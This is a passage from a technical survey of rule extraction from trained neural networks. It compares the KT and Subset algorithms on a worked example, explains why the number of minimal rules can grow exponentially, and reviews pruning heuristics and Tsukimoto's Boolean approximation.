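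Z means "something is cancelling P". Each P needs its own Z because some combinations take more to cancel than others. For example, x₅ alone is enough to cancel x₁ and x₄, so one of the rules for that pair is "if x₅ then Z", but x₅ alone is not enough to cancel x₁ and x₃. If both pairs shared one Z, x₅ would also block the rule for x₁ and x₃, and the rules would give the wrong answer whenever x₁, x₃ and x₅ were the only inputs on.

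No rule concludes "not Z", so a program that runs the rules has to treat Z as false when none of the rules for Z applies. It must check all of those rules before it uses the final rule.

### Subset on the example unit

Suppose that the caps are high enough to have no effect. The four positive links have nine subsets that exceed the bias of 6.5.

| Positive subset P | Sum | Excess over the bias | Minimal negative subsets that cancel it |
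|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 9 | 2.5 | none |
| x₁, x₃ | 8 | 1.5 | x₅ and x₆ together |
| x₁, x₄ | 7 | 0.5 | x₅ alone; x₆ alone |
| x₂, x₃ | 7 | 0.5 | x₅ alone; x₆ alone |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 12 | 5.5 | none |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 11 | 4.5 | none |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | 10 | 3.5 | none |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | 9 | 2.5 | none |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 14 | 7.5 | none |

The two negative inputs can subtract at most 2, so nothing can cancel a subset that exceeds the bias by more than that. In those cases Z is never true, and the final rule is simply "if P, then the unit is on". For x₁ and x₃, Subset writes two rules:

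- If x₅ and x₆, then Z.
- If x₁ and x₃ and not Z, then the unit is on.

For x₁ and x₄ it writes three, with a new condition Z′:

- If x₅, then Z′.
- If x₆, then Z′.
- If x₁ and x₄ and not Z′, then the unit is on.

The pair x₂ and x₃ needs three rules of the same form. One unit with six inputs therefore produces 14 rules, of which nine are final rules and five are for the Z conditions.

Substituting for Z gives ten ordinary conjunctive rules. "Not Z" means that at least one of x₅ and x₆ is off, so the rule for x₁ and x₃ splits into one rule with "not x₅" and another with "not x₆". "Not Z′" means that both are off, so the rule for x₁ and x₄ stays whole. The rules for {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₁, x₂, x₄} and all four positive inputs are redundant because x₁ and x₂ are enough on their own. Deleting these three leaves the seven minimal rules.

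### Why minimal positive subsets are not enough

Four of the nine positive subsets in step 1 are minimal: x₁ with x₂, x₁ with x₃, x₁ with x₄, and x₂ with x₃. The other five each contain at least one of these pairs, so they look redundant, and dropping them would save work.

This shortcut would lose two of the seven rules, "x₁ and x₃ and x₄" and "x₂ and x₃ and x₄". Together, x₁ and x₃ exceed the bias by 1.5, so the unit stays on if one negative input is on, but not if both are. Adding x₄ raises the excess to 3.5, which is enough to keep the unit on even with both. So x₄ isn't needed to exceed the bias, but it removes the need for any condition on x₅ and x₆. Similarly, x₂ and x₃ need both negative inputs to be off unless x₄ is on.

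The five rules left by the shortcut would miss four of the 29 inputs that switch the unit on. One has every input on except x₂, and its sum is 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 8, well above the bias. The other three have x₂, x₃ and x₄ on, x₁ off, and at least one of the negative inputs on.

Step 1 of Subset looks for positive subsets that exceed the bias, whether or not they are minimal. Step 2 looks only for minimal sets. The restriction is safe in this step because if x₅ alone is enough to make Z true, a further rule for x₅ and x₆ together would never change Z.

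With all the positive subsets available, Subset reproduces the unit exactly. Suppose an input pattern switches the unit on, and P is the set of all its active positive inputs. The sum exceeds the bias even with the active negative inputs included, so P exceeds the bias by itself and the negative inputs are too weak to cancel it. Z is therefore false, and the rule for P applies. Conversely, if a rule for some P applies, the active negative inputs are too weak to cancel P, and any other active positive inputs can only raise the sum, so the unit switches on. For units with no negative weights, the minimal positive subsets would be enough, because no other input could lower the sum.

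### Where the two algorithms agree and differ

KT and Subset both work through the hidden and output units one at a time, starting with combinations of positive weights whose sum exceeds the bias. For confirming rules, they also apply the same worst-case reasoning to the negative inputs. If the search has no limits and a unit counts as "on" when its sum exceeds the bias, their confirming rules are logically equivalent.

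KT and Subset can need very different numbers of rules, however, because KT specifies which negative inputs must be off, while Subset specifies which ones must not all be on. Suppose a positive combination exceeds the bias by 1.5 and the unit has ten negative inputs with weights of −1. The unit stays on if one negative input is on, but not if two are. Subset needs 45 rules for Z, one for each pair. KT needs only ten rules, but each requires nine inputs to be off. If the combination exceeds the bias by 8.5 instead, the unit stays on with up to eight negative inputs on. Subset then needs ten rules for Z, each with nine conditions, whereas KT needs 45 rules that each require two inputs to be off.

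KT also produces disconfirming rules, while Subset describes only when a unit is on and leaves "off" as the default. KT needs no prior knowledge of the problem, so it can run on a network that started from random weights, whereas Towell and Shavlik ran Subset on their KBANN networks.

The most practical difference between KT and Subset is how they limit the search. KT restricts the number of conditions in a rule, and Subset restricts the number of subsets it collects. Some restriction is unavoidable. Towell and Shavlik write in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that Subset would in the limit reproduce the behaviour of the whole network, but that the number of combinations makes the unrestricted method "impossible to implement".

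## Why the number of rules grows exponentially

The literature on unrestricted subset search often conflates the number of candidate sets that a program may have to test with the number of rules in the correct answer. A more efficient search can avoid testing most candidates, but it cannot shorten the correct answer, which for some units is far too long to use.

### How many candidates there are

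A unit with n inputs has 3ⁿ possible conjunctions. The sign argument reduces this number to 2ⁿ, as it reduced the example unit's 729 candidates to 64. Zhang and colleagues credit KT with this reduction. For 20 inputs, the number falls from about 3.5 billion to about one million.

But 2ⁿ still doubles with every extra input. Fu's description of KT in the 1991 abstract as generating rules "efficiently" is therefore true for small units, or for searches that limit the number of conditions per rule, but not for KT in general.

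The promoter network has 228 input units. A unit connected to all of them has 3²²⁸ possible conjunctions, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸, which the sign argument reduces to 2²²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶⁸. A computer that tested a billion of these per second would need about 10⁵² years. The four inputs for each DNA position exclude one another, but this still leaves 4⁵⁷ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁴, which is still too many to test.

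### How many rules the answer contains

A search with many candidates can still produce a short answer. If one of 20 inputs has a weight above the bias, and the other weights are all positive but add up to less than the bias, the complete answer is a single rule with one condition.

The opposite extreme is a unit with 20 inputs, each with a weight of +10, and a bias of 95. Any ten active inputs give a sum of 100 and switch the unit on, while nine give only 90. (The sum is always at least 5 away from the bias, so the on/off assumption fits this unit well.) Every set of ten inputs is therefore both sufficient and minimal, so the number of rules is the number of ways to choose 10 inputs from 20, which is 184,756. A similar unit with 30 inputs, of which any 15 are enough, has 155,117,520 rules.

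A single M-of-N rule describes the 20-input unit completely: it is on if at least 10 of the 20 inputs are on.

A unit with 20 inputs can have at most 184,756 minimal rules. *Counting inequivalent monotone Boolean functions* (Stephen and Yusun, 2012) derives this limit for all monotone functions, whose output never switches from on to off when an input is turned on. Any unit is monotone once all its weights are positive. The set of inputs in one minimal rule never contains the set in another. By Sperner's theorem, a collection of subsets of n things, none containing another, has at most as many members as there are subsets of size n/2 (rounded down if n is odd). The worst case is therefore a unit with equal weights and a bias in the middle.

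| Inputs | Conjunctions (3ⁿ) | After the sign argument (2ⁿ) | Most rules a unit can need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 20 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 252 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 | 184,756 |
| 30 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 billion | 155,117,520 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 228 | 6 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 4 × 10⁶⁸ | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |

The last column is close to 2ⁿ divided by √(πn/2). That divisor is only about 5.6 for 20 inputs and 19 for 228, so in the worst case the number of rules grows almost as fast as the number of candidate subsets.

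### Why no shorter list exists

Deleting any rule from a unit's list of minimal rules makes the list wrong. Showing that no shorter list of different rules would work takes a further argument.

The useful literal for a variable x is "x" if its weight is positive and "not x" if its weight is negative. Each minimal set S has a borderline input, in which the literals of S are true and all the other useful literals are false. Now consider any correct DNF for the unit.

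1. The unit is on for the borderline input, because S is sufficient. Some rule R in the DNF must therefore cover this input.
2. The only useful literals that R can contain are members of S, because the others are all false for this input. R may also contain literals that are not useful.
3. Delete those other literals from R. The remaining set is still sufficient, because the deleted literals only stated what the worst case already assumes.
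4. The remaining set is a sufficient subset of S. Since S is minimal, it must be the whole of S.

The useful literals in R are therefore exactly those in S. A rule built around one minimal set cannot cover the borderline input of another, so any DNF needs at least one separate rule for each minimal set.

In the example unit, the borderline input for "x₁ and x₂" has x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ on. The one for "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅" has x₁, x₃ and x₆ on. A single rule covering both could use only conditions that are true of both, namely x₁, x₆ and not x₄. But these conditions also hold when only x₁, x₅ and x₆ are on, giving a sum of 3, which is below the bias of 6.5. The same problem arises for any two of the seven rules, so seven is the minimum.

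*Combinatorial and Algorithmic Properties of One Matrix Structure at Monotone Boolean Functions* (2019) states a related result: a monotone function has only one irredundant DNF, and it consists of all the function's prime implicants. (A DNF is irredundant if it contains nothing that one could delete without changing the function.)

The borderline inputs also explain why the equal-weight unit needs so many rules. When all 20 of its inputs are on, all 184,756 rules apply and any one would be enough, but when exactly ten are on, only one rule applies. There are 184,756 combinations with exactly ten inputs on, about 18% of all possible combinations, and each needs a separate rule.

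Describing when the unit is off does not help much. The 20-input unit is off whenever at least 11 inputs are off, and expressing this condition takes 167,960 disconfirming rules.

### What a faster search can save

Marques-Silva and colleagues found a search that does almost no unnecessary work. It sorts the weights of the all-positive form from largest to smallest and decides for each literal in turn whether to include it. Like KT, it stops extending a set once the set is sufficient, and like Subset's branch and bound, it abandons a partial set that would still be insufficient if all the remaining weights were added.

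Every branch that the search enters leads to at least one minimal set. After sorting, the time between rules grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The total time therefore grows roughly as the number of rules multiplied by the number of inputs, however many candidates there are.

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets. For each of 94,174 instances, it listed the minimal sufficient sets whose literals were true of that instance, up to one million. It took 0.23 seconds on average and never more than 12 seconds. The same method can list all of a unit's rules if it is given the instance in which all the useful literals are true.

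Listing the 155 million rules of the 30-input unit would take about half an hour at a million rules every 12 seconds, and reading them at one per second would take almost five years. No search can avoid this if the output has to be an exact DNF, because writing out the answer takes at least one step per rule.

### Giving up exactness or DNF

A different rule format can reduce the output to a single rule. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer look for the M-of-N rule that best fits a unit's weights. The number of candidates is again exponential, with more than 46 billion possible rules for 20 inputs. But for any given M and N, the best candidate uses the N inputs with the largest weights, ignoring sign. When inputs take the values −1 and +1, applying this fact and checking the sign of the bias leaves only 110 candidates, so the search takes little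 computation.

On the promoter task, their method produced a rule that requires at least 5 of 13 nucleotides to be in specified positions. Written in DNF, it would become 1,287 rules with five conditions each. However, the M-of-N rule only approximates the network. It classified 87.6% of the test examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network.

M-of-N rules that mention each input only once cannot describe every unit exactly, even when nested inside one another. Fletcher (1995), in *A Study of the Design and Analysis of Feed Forward Neural Networks*, examined an earlier proposal to describe each unit with such nested rules. The proposal works for up to three inputs, but Fletcher found a counterexample with four, whose minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. A unit with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a bias of 3.5 has these minimal sets. Fletcher concluded that the aim of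 mentioning each input once was "basically flawed" and returned to ordinary Boolean logic.

The unit's own inequality is always both short and exact. It needs only 21 numbers for 20 inputs, but it is the format that rule extraction is meant to replace.

The alternative is to keep the DNF and accept some errors. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) proves that the majority function, which is on when at least half of its n inputs are on, can be approximated by a DNF with 2^O(√n/ε) rules that is wrong on at most a share ε of all input combinations. (The O stands for an unspecified constant factor in the exponent.) For a fixed ε, the exponent then grows with √n instead of n. But this helps only in large units. With 100 inputs and an error share of 10%, √n/ε is 100, the same as n, so the bound guarantees no saving.

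### Which weights produce long lists

When all the weights are equal, the number of rules depends on the bias. For a unit with 20 inputs:

| Active inputs needed | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 5 | 15,504 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| 15 | 15,504 |
| 19 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 |

The list of rules is short when the weights differ greatly in size. If each weight is twice the next, as in 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, then each is larger than all the smaller ones combined, and the sum works like a binary number. With a bias of 20.5, the unit has only four rules: 32 alone, 16 with 8, 16 with 4 and 2, and 16 with 4 and 1. A unit with n such weights never needs more than n rules, whatever its bias.

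A few dominant weights usually keep the list of rules short too, unless the bias makes the unit's output depend on the small weights. This can happen in a unit with two weights of 200 and eighteen of 10.

- With a bias of 385, it needs both large weights, and the small ones cannot make up for a missing one. There is one rule.
- With a bias of 195, either large weight is enough by itself, and all the small ones together are not. There are two rules.
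- With a bias of 285, both large weights are enough, but so is one of them with any nine of the small ones. There are 97,241 rules.

Similar weights are common enough in trained networks to be a problem. Towell and Shavlik report that training tends to group the links in their networks into loose clusters, so they could replace many conjunctive rules with M-of-N rules by clustering the weights.

### The 1994 claim of an efficient algorithm

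In *Interpretation of Neural Networks as Boolean Transfer-Functions*, Fletcher and Hinde (1994) present an algorithm that converts neural networks into Boolean functions and call it "both complete and efficient". A complete algorithm finds all the rules, so it must produce 184,756 of them for the equal-weight unit with 20 inputs.

The abstract gives a time bound, but at least one library catalogue prints it without superscripts. Read literally, the formula there simplifies to N − 1 steps for N inputs. This is impossible for a complete algorithm that writes out a DNF, since 19 steps cannot produce 184,756 rules. The intended bound is almost certainly

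2^(N−1) − 2^(N/2−1) + 1

which gives 523,777 steps for 20 inputs. This is about 2.8 times the number of rules, so the claim is consistent with the lower limit, but the bound is exponential.

Fletcher's thesis, published a year later, probably describes the same algorithm. As in the knapsack problem, it treats the bias as a package and the weights as parcels to fit into it, but it looks for every set of parcels that overfills the package and would fit if any one parcel were removed. For weights of 9, 4, 6 and 7 and a bias of 14, these sets are {9, 6}, {9, 7} and {4, 6, 7}. Sorting the weights first guarantees that every set found is minimal, and it reduced the running time by 30% on a problem with 12 inputs.

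Fletcher puts the worst case at 2^(N−1) steps and calls it "still exponential". Writing out the full truth table and then simplifying it takes 2^(N+1) steps, so "efficient" here means about four times faster than the most obvious method. The thesis also says that the number of rules can grow at a rate of 2^(N−1). This is too pessimistic, because it would give 524,288 rules for 20 inputs, nearly three times the true maximum.

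One of Fletcher's shortcuts shows that a smaller search can produce more rules. If the bias is more than half the total weight, the program finds the conditions that switch the unit off and negates the result. For a unit that needs 18 of 20 equally weighted inputs, the basic procedure builds more than a million sets to find 190 rules. Searching for the "off" conditions instead takes only 1,351 sets but produces 1,140 rules, and their negation is no longer a DNF.

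The thesis reports good results on small networks. The method extracted three conjunctive rules for pushing to the right from a controller with six yes-or-no inputs, trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. But a large character-recognition network produced a rule with several thousand conjunctions. Fletcher judged the method intractable for units with more than about 40 inputs and found that people stop understanding the rules well before that point.

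These limits depend on each unit's fan-in, not on the size of the network. Another of Fletcher's character-recognition networks had 64 inputs but connected each hidden unit to only 16 of them, which reduced the maximum number of rules per hidden unit from 1.8 × 10¹⁸ to 12,870.

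## Heuristics that shorten the search

A program describing a hidden unit with dozens of inputs can save time without losing any rules by skipping sets of inputs that could never produce a new one. It can also save time by accepting the loss of some rules. Users mainly care whether the search stays sound, meaning that every rule it produces is true of the unit, and complete, meaning that the rules together cover every combination of inputs that switches the unit on.

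### A ceiling on the number of conditions

The oldest shortcut is to limit the number of conditions in a rule. Saito and Nakano's medical diagnosis system of 1988 had one limit for plain conditions and another for negated ones. KT uses a single limit, k, and Tsukimoto's later method also restricts the length of terms. For a unit with n inputs, a fixed limit of k conditions makes the number of candidate sets grow as nᵏ instead of 2ⁿ. With 20 inputs and a limit of three, the search tests 1,350 sets instead of about a million.

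On the example unit, a ceiling has these effects:

| Most conditions allowed | Sets to test | Minimal rules found | Active inputs covered, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 41 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 56 | 7 | 29 |
| no ceiling | 63 | 7 | 29 |

A ceiling of three misses two inputs, the one with only x₁ and x₄ on and the one with only x₂ and x₃ on. Both have a sum of 7, so the unit stays on only because x₅ and x₆ are both off, and a rule for either input needs two extra conditions to specify that.

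KT remains sound with a ceiling, because every rule still has to pass the worst-case test. How many rules the ceiling excludes depends on the weights. The equal-weight unit with 20 inputs, any ten of which switch it on, has no rule with fewer than ten conditions. With a ceiling of nine, the search finds no rules, so the extracted description is of a unit that never switches on, although the real unit is on for 59% of input combinations. A ceiling of ten recovers every rule but leaves 616,665 sets to test, more than half of the total.

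Towell and Shavlik object that a ceiling has to be set in advance, and that one that balances the number of rules against their accuracy acceptably in one domain may not do so in another. Their more serious objection is that some problems need long rules. In one of their two DNA problems, they inferred from the initial rules that the smallest safe ceiling could mean considering more than 100,000 sets. They do not show the calculation, but the figure may come from a promoter rule with 17 conditions, since a group of 17 links has 131,072 subsets.

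### How a ceiling can produce false rules

A ceiling could do more damage in Saito and Nakano's system than in KT, because the system tested its candidates differently. It ran the whole network twice for each candidate rule. In the first run, it set the inputs named in the plain conditions to 1 and all the others to 0. In the second, it also set the negated inputs to 1. The system accepted the rule if the network gave the diagnosis in the first run but not in the second.

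Suppose this procedure runs on the example unit with a limit of one negated condition, and the candidate is "x₁ and x₄ and not x₅". In the first run, the sum is 7 and the unit is on. Turning on x₅ lowers the sum to 6 and switches the unit off, so the candidate passes. But x₆ can also switch the unit off, and the rule has no condition on it. The true rule needs both negated conditions, but the limit allows only one, and the system accepts a shorter, false rule instead. The worst-case test would have rejected the candidate because it assumes from the start that x₆ is on.

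Saito and Nakano also restricted the search to combinations of conditions that occur in the training examples, a restriction that El Mekkaoui and colleagues list among the usual ways to simplify subset search. If no patient in the data had both a rash and a stiff neck, the search would skip any rule that requires both. When the worst-case test decides which rules to accept, this restriction cannot make a rule false. It also keeps every rule that applies to a training example, since the conditions of such a rule all hold in that example. It can only lose rules that apply solely to new cases with combinations missing from the data, but a user might particularly want an explanation for those cases.

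Another of their methods, RN, avoids listing combinations. As *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes it, RN starts from a positive training example and changes one input at a time to find the range over which the network's answer stays positive. It joins these ranges with "and" to form a rule, then narrows the rule to exclude any negative training examples it covers. It repeats this process until the rules cover every positive example.

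Testing inputs one at a time takes little computation, but it reveals little about what happens when several change together. Take the example unit with x₁, x₂ and x₃ on and the rest off, which gives a sum of 12. Changing any single input leaves the sum at 7 or more, so the unit stays on. The first version of the rule would have no conditions, which would mean the unit is always on. Negative training examples would remove some of the error, but only where such examples exist.

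### Sorting the weights and dropping hopeless branches

Sorting a unit's weights before the search can greatly reduce the work without losing any rules. The idea goes back at least to Gallant's MACIE, which used it to explain one conclusion at a time. According to Baron, MACIE listed the inputs that supported the conclusion, sorted them by decreasing weight, and added them to the rule until the used weights outweighed the unused ones.

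A program can find all the rules by building sets in the same order and extending each set only with later literals. In its all-positive form, the example unit has weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a bias of 8.5.

Like Subset's branch and bound, the program drops a partial set when adding all the later weights would not bring its total above the bias. The pair x₂ and x₄ has a total weight of 6, and only the two weights of 1 are left to add. The total can reach at most 8, which is not above the bias, so the program tries neither.

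Because the weights are sorted, the program can then skip the later pairs containing x₂ too. Replacing x₄ with "not x₅" or "not x₆" gives a pair with a smaller total weight and even less weight left to add, so it must also fail.

The complete search extends eight sets, counting the empty one. Each row of the table shows what happens when the program adds one more literal to the set on the left. Each figure in brackets is the total weight of a dropped set and all the literals that could still join it.

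| Set being extended | Its weight | Additions that give a rule | Additions worth extending | Addition at which the search gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | none | x₁; x₂ | x₃ (3 + 4 = 7) |
| x₁ | 5 | x₂ | x₃; x₄ | not x₅ (6 + 1 = 7) |
| x₁, x₃ | 8 | x₄; not x₅; not x₆ | none | none |
| x₁, x₄ | 7 | none | not x₅ | not x₆ (8 + 0 = 8) |
| x₁, x₄, not x₅ | 8 | not x₆ | none | none |
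| x₂ | 4 | none | x₃ | x₄ (6 + 2 = 8) |
| x₂, x₃ | 7 | x₄ | not x₅ | not x₆ (8 + 0 = 8) |
| x₂, x₃, not x₅ | 8 | not x₆ | none | none |

The program examines 19 non-empty sets instead of 63. Seven are rules, seven are partial sets that it extends, and five cannot lead to a rule. It produces no subsumed rules to delete afterwards, because the last literal added is always the lightest in its set and the set was insufficient without it.

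The search is sound because each rule passes the worst-case test. It is also complete because it skips only sets that are insufficient or contain a smaller sufficient set.

### What sorting saves in practice

Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, in *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, use a sorted tree of this kind with two pruning rules. The program cuts everything below a sufficient set, and it cuts a set's later neighbours once that set and all its extensions have failed. In its basic form the algorithm does not look ahead, so it must follow a branch with no sufficient sets to the bottom before it can cut anything. On the example unit it would visit 25 non-empty sets instead of 19 and find the same seven rules.

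In tests on randomly generated units with up to about 20 inputs, the algorithm visited only a small fraction of the tree. The number of visits still seemed to grow exponentially, which is unavoidable when the number of minimal sets does. In the basic version, visits per rule also rose with the number of inputs. An improved version stores the minimum sum needed to make a branch worth entering. With this change, visits per rule seemed to level off at around four, so better pruning could save few additional visits on such units.

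*A search technique for rule extraction from trained neural networks* (Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya, 1999) uses sorted weights to prune the search in networks with yes-or-no inputs. Its algorithm, COMBO, works through the candidate sets level by level, with the sets on each level sorted from highest to lowest by the minimum sum each one guarantees. Once one set fails, all later sets on that level must fail too.

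This kind of search needs few comparisons with the bias. On the example unit, it finds all seven rules in 11 comparisons. x₁ fails on its own, so no single literal is enough. The pair x₁ and x₂ passes, but x₁ and x₃ fails, which rules out the other 13 pairs. The search then skips any set that contains a rule already found. Of the remaining sets of three literals, four pass before the first failure, and of the remaining sets of four, two pass before the first failure.

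The drawback is that the program has to add up and sort 41 sets to make those 11 comparisons. Bader and colleagues point out that building and sorting a level can involve exponentially many sets, even when the search is about to discard most of them. Their own tree search sorts only the individual weights and can build each branch when it reaches it. Both searches are sound and complete for a single on/off unit, so the choice between them affects only time and memory.

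Sorting is lossless here because the worst-case test treats the inputs as independent. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses the same ordering to look for M-of-N rules that describe units in image-recognition networks, which reduces an exponential search to a polynomial one. But it scores rules by their error rate on real inputs, some of which are highly correlated. Two inputs with large weights that nearly always switch on together may be less informative than one with a large weight and one with a smaller weight that vary separately. The ordering is therefore only a heuristic in general, and the search may miss the best rule.

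### Ordering whole inputs

A program can also order the input patterns. One pattern ranks above another if every helpful literal that is true in the lower pattern is also true in the higher one. If the unit is on for a pattern, it is also on for every pattern ranked above it, and if it is off, it is also off for every pattern ranked below. This is a partial order because many pairs of patterns can't be ranked, since each makes true a helpful literal that is false in the other.

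On the example unit, a query with x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ on shows that the unit is on. This settles 16 patterns, because the other 15 differ from the queried one only by changes that raise the sum, such as turning x₃ on or x₅ off. A query with x₁, x₃, x₅ and x₆ on shows that the unit is off and settles four patterns, since turning off x₁, x₃ or both lowers the sum further.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, define a partial order on a network's input patterns and use it to reduce the number the search has to consider. Separate simplification rules then shorten the list of extracted rules. The method does not need to search individual units as long as the ordering holds for the whole network.

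A ranking of input patterns that works for a single unit may not hold for a whole network. Suppose an input has positive weights to two hidden units, and the output unit has a positive weight from one and a negative weight from the other. Turning the input on may then switch the output on or off, depending on the other inputs, so the pattern with the input on can't safely be ranked above or below the pattern with it off. A single unit never has this problem, because each input has only one weight.

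Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for networks with a structure they call regular. For other networks, they apply it to regular subnetworks and combine the results. The combined rules are still sound, but in an earlier report on the method, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledge that they "have to drop completeness". Mayer-Eichberger (2006), in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, overstates the problem in saying that the method loses both properties on arbitrary networks. Because the rules remain sound, users can rely on a rule when it applies, even if other cases have no rule.

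### Caps on positive and negative subsets

Subset caps the number of subsets instead of the length of rules, so it can keep a rule with 17 conditions if the search reaches that rule before hitting the cap on positive subsets (βₚ) or negative subsets (βₙ).

Capping the number of positive subsets leaves the remaining rules sound, because each positive subset has its own final rule and its own Z condition. But Subset treats a unit as off when no rule applies, so it wrongly treats the unit as off for any input that only the discarded rules would have covered.

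How much coverage the cap loses depends on the order in which the search finds subsets. The example unit has nine positive subsets that exceed the bias. Suppose βₚ is 4. If the search finds the smallest subsets first, it keeps the four pairs x₁ with x₂, x₁ with x₃, x₁ with x₄, and x₂ with x₃. Their rules cover 25 of the 29 active inputs. If it instead extends the pair x₁ and x₂ as far as it can before trying other subsets, the first four subsets it finds all contain that pair. Together, their rules cover only the 16 inputs that "x₁ and x₂" covers alone.

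A cap on the negative subsets is more dangerous, because these subsets are the exceptions to a rule. With βₙ set to 1, Subset finds only one of the two negative inputs that can cancel x₁ and x₄. If it finds x₅, it writes:

- If x₅, then Z′.
- If x₁ and x₄ and not Z′, then the unit is on.

When only x₁, x₄ and x₆ are on, no rule makes Z′ true, so the rules classify the unit as on, although its sum is 6 and it is off. The same error occurs when only x₂ and x₃ are on. With no cap on the positive subsets, the rules still cover all 29 inputs that turn the unit on, but they also cover two that leave it off.

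Larger units can have more errors. In the earlier example with ten negative inputs of −1, where 45 pairs can each cancel the positive combination, a cap of ten leaves 35 of them without a rule. Lowering βₚ is therefore safer than lowering βₙ if a user has to shorten the search. A program could also discard any positive subset whose negative search reaches the cap, which would keep the rules sound but leave more gaps.

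Towell and Shavlik adjusted both caps to get a reasonably sized rule set, and got about 300 rules for each of their DNA problems. They say that reproducing the networks more accurately generally takes many more rules. To get a set of promoter rules short enough to print, they lowered the caps further, and the resulting rules were wrong on about 25% of the training examples.

### Dropping small weights

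Another way to shorten the search is to treat small weights as zero, since each input removed halves the number of candidate sets. Dropping a small positive weight can lose rules but cannot make one false, because the worst case already assumes that the input is off. Dropping a small negative weight can make a rule false, because the worst case assumes that the input is on. Without x₅ and x₆, the example unit appears to have four rules, one for each of the four pairs above, and they wrongly apply to seven input patterns that leave the unit off. A safer method is to subtract the dropped negative weights from the bias, which raises it from 6.5 to 8.5. This leaves three rules, "x₁ and x₂", "x₁ and x₃ and x₄" and "x₂ and x₃ and x₄", which are all true and cover 24 of the 29 patterns that turn the unit on. Sometimes small weights make no difference. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit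 has three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1, and it needs two of the heavy links to switch on. Two heavy links alone reach 12.2, while one heavy link with all four light ones reaches only 10.5, which is too low, so dropping the light links changes nothing. But this has to be checked for the group as a whole, since fifty links of −0.1 can lower the sum as much as one link of −5. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the differences between extracted rules and the network to the combined effect of low-weight links that the rules leave out.

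## Tsukimoto's polynomial-time Boolean approximation

Hiroshi Tsukimoto, then at Toshiba, looked for the yes-or-no function closest to a unit's real-valued output, whereas Fu, Towell and Shavlik looked for conditions that guarantee an active unit. *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (1997) presents a "polynomial" algorithm for finding this function, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. The journal version, *Extracting rules from trained neural networks* (2000), makes the same claim. But some units have exponentially many minimal rules, and no algorithm can write them all out in polynomial time, so the claim has to depend on leaving some rules out.

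### Rounding the table of activations

A unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns, so a table of 2ⁿ activations describes it completely. A Boolean function has a table of the same size that contains only 0s and 1s. Tsukimoto measures the distance between the two tables by summing the squared differences between their rows. Each row contributes separately, so the nearest Boolean function has a 1 wherever the activation is above 0.5 and a 0 wherever it is below.

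The fullest account of the method is a US patent, Tsukimoto's *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy* (2002). One of its examples is a small network trained on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden unit has weights of 2.51 on x and −4.80 on y, and a bias of 0.83.

| x | y | Sum minus bias | Activation | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
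| 0 | 0 | −0.83 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5.63 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

The rounded column is the function "x and not y". The mean squared error is about 0.03, and most of it comes from the first row, where 0.30 becomes 0.

Even the nearest Boolean function can be a poor approximation of a unit. Another unit in the patent has weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 and a bias of 0.5. Its activation always lies between 0.38 and 0.68, so rounding to 0 or 1 changes every value by at least 0.32. The method still produces two rules, "x₁" and "x₂ and x₃ and x₄". These are correct about when the activation is above 0.5, but a reader could easily think they describe a unit that switches fully on and off. KT with a cut-off of 0.9 would find no confirming rules for this unit.

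### Testing a term without the table

Filling in the whole table takes exponential time. Tsukimoto avoids this by testing each possible term (a conjunction of literals) separately. A term belongs to the rounded function if the activation is at least 0.5 in every row where the term is true, so it is enough to check whichever of those rows has the lowest activation.

Kakimoto, Morita and Tsukimoto, in *Data Mining from Functional Brain Images*, state the test for a linear formula p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ + pₙ₊₁, whose value is itself the output. The term belongs if

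pₙ₊₁ + (coefficients of the term's plain literals) + (negative coefficients of inputs not in the term) ≥ 0.5

In a logistic unit, the activation is at least 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum is at least equal to the bias. The constant pₙ₊₁ is the bias with its sign reversed, so the test becomes

(weights of inputs fixed at 1) + (negative weights of free inputs) ≥ θ

This is the worst-case test for a sufficient set, with ≥ in place of >, though the patent's formula uses >. The two versions differ only when the worst-case total exactly equals the bias. The activation is then 0.5, equally far from 0 and 1, so rounding it either way gives a nearest function. Without a limit on term length, Tsukimoto's method therefore finds the same seven rules for the example unit as the earlier algorithms.

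The test is older than the 1997 paper. Morita and Tsukimoto (1999) use it on regression formulas in *Inference apparatus and method for processing instances using linear functions*, a patent they applied for in 1995. They justify adding the other negative coefficients by the same worst-case reasoning.

Their patent also includes an example of the slower method. A formula predicts whether a product's quality will be excellent:

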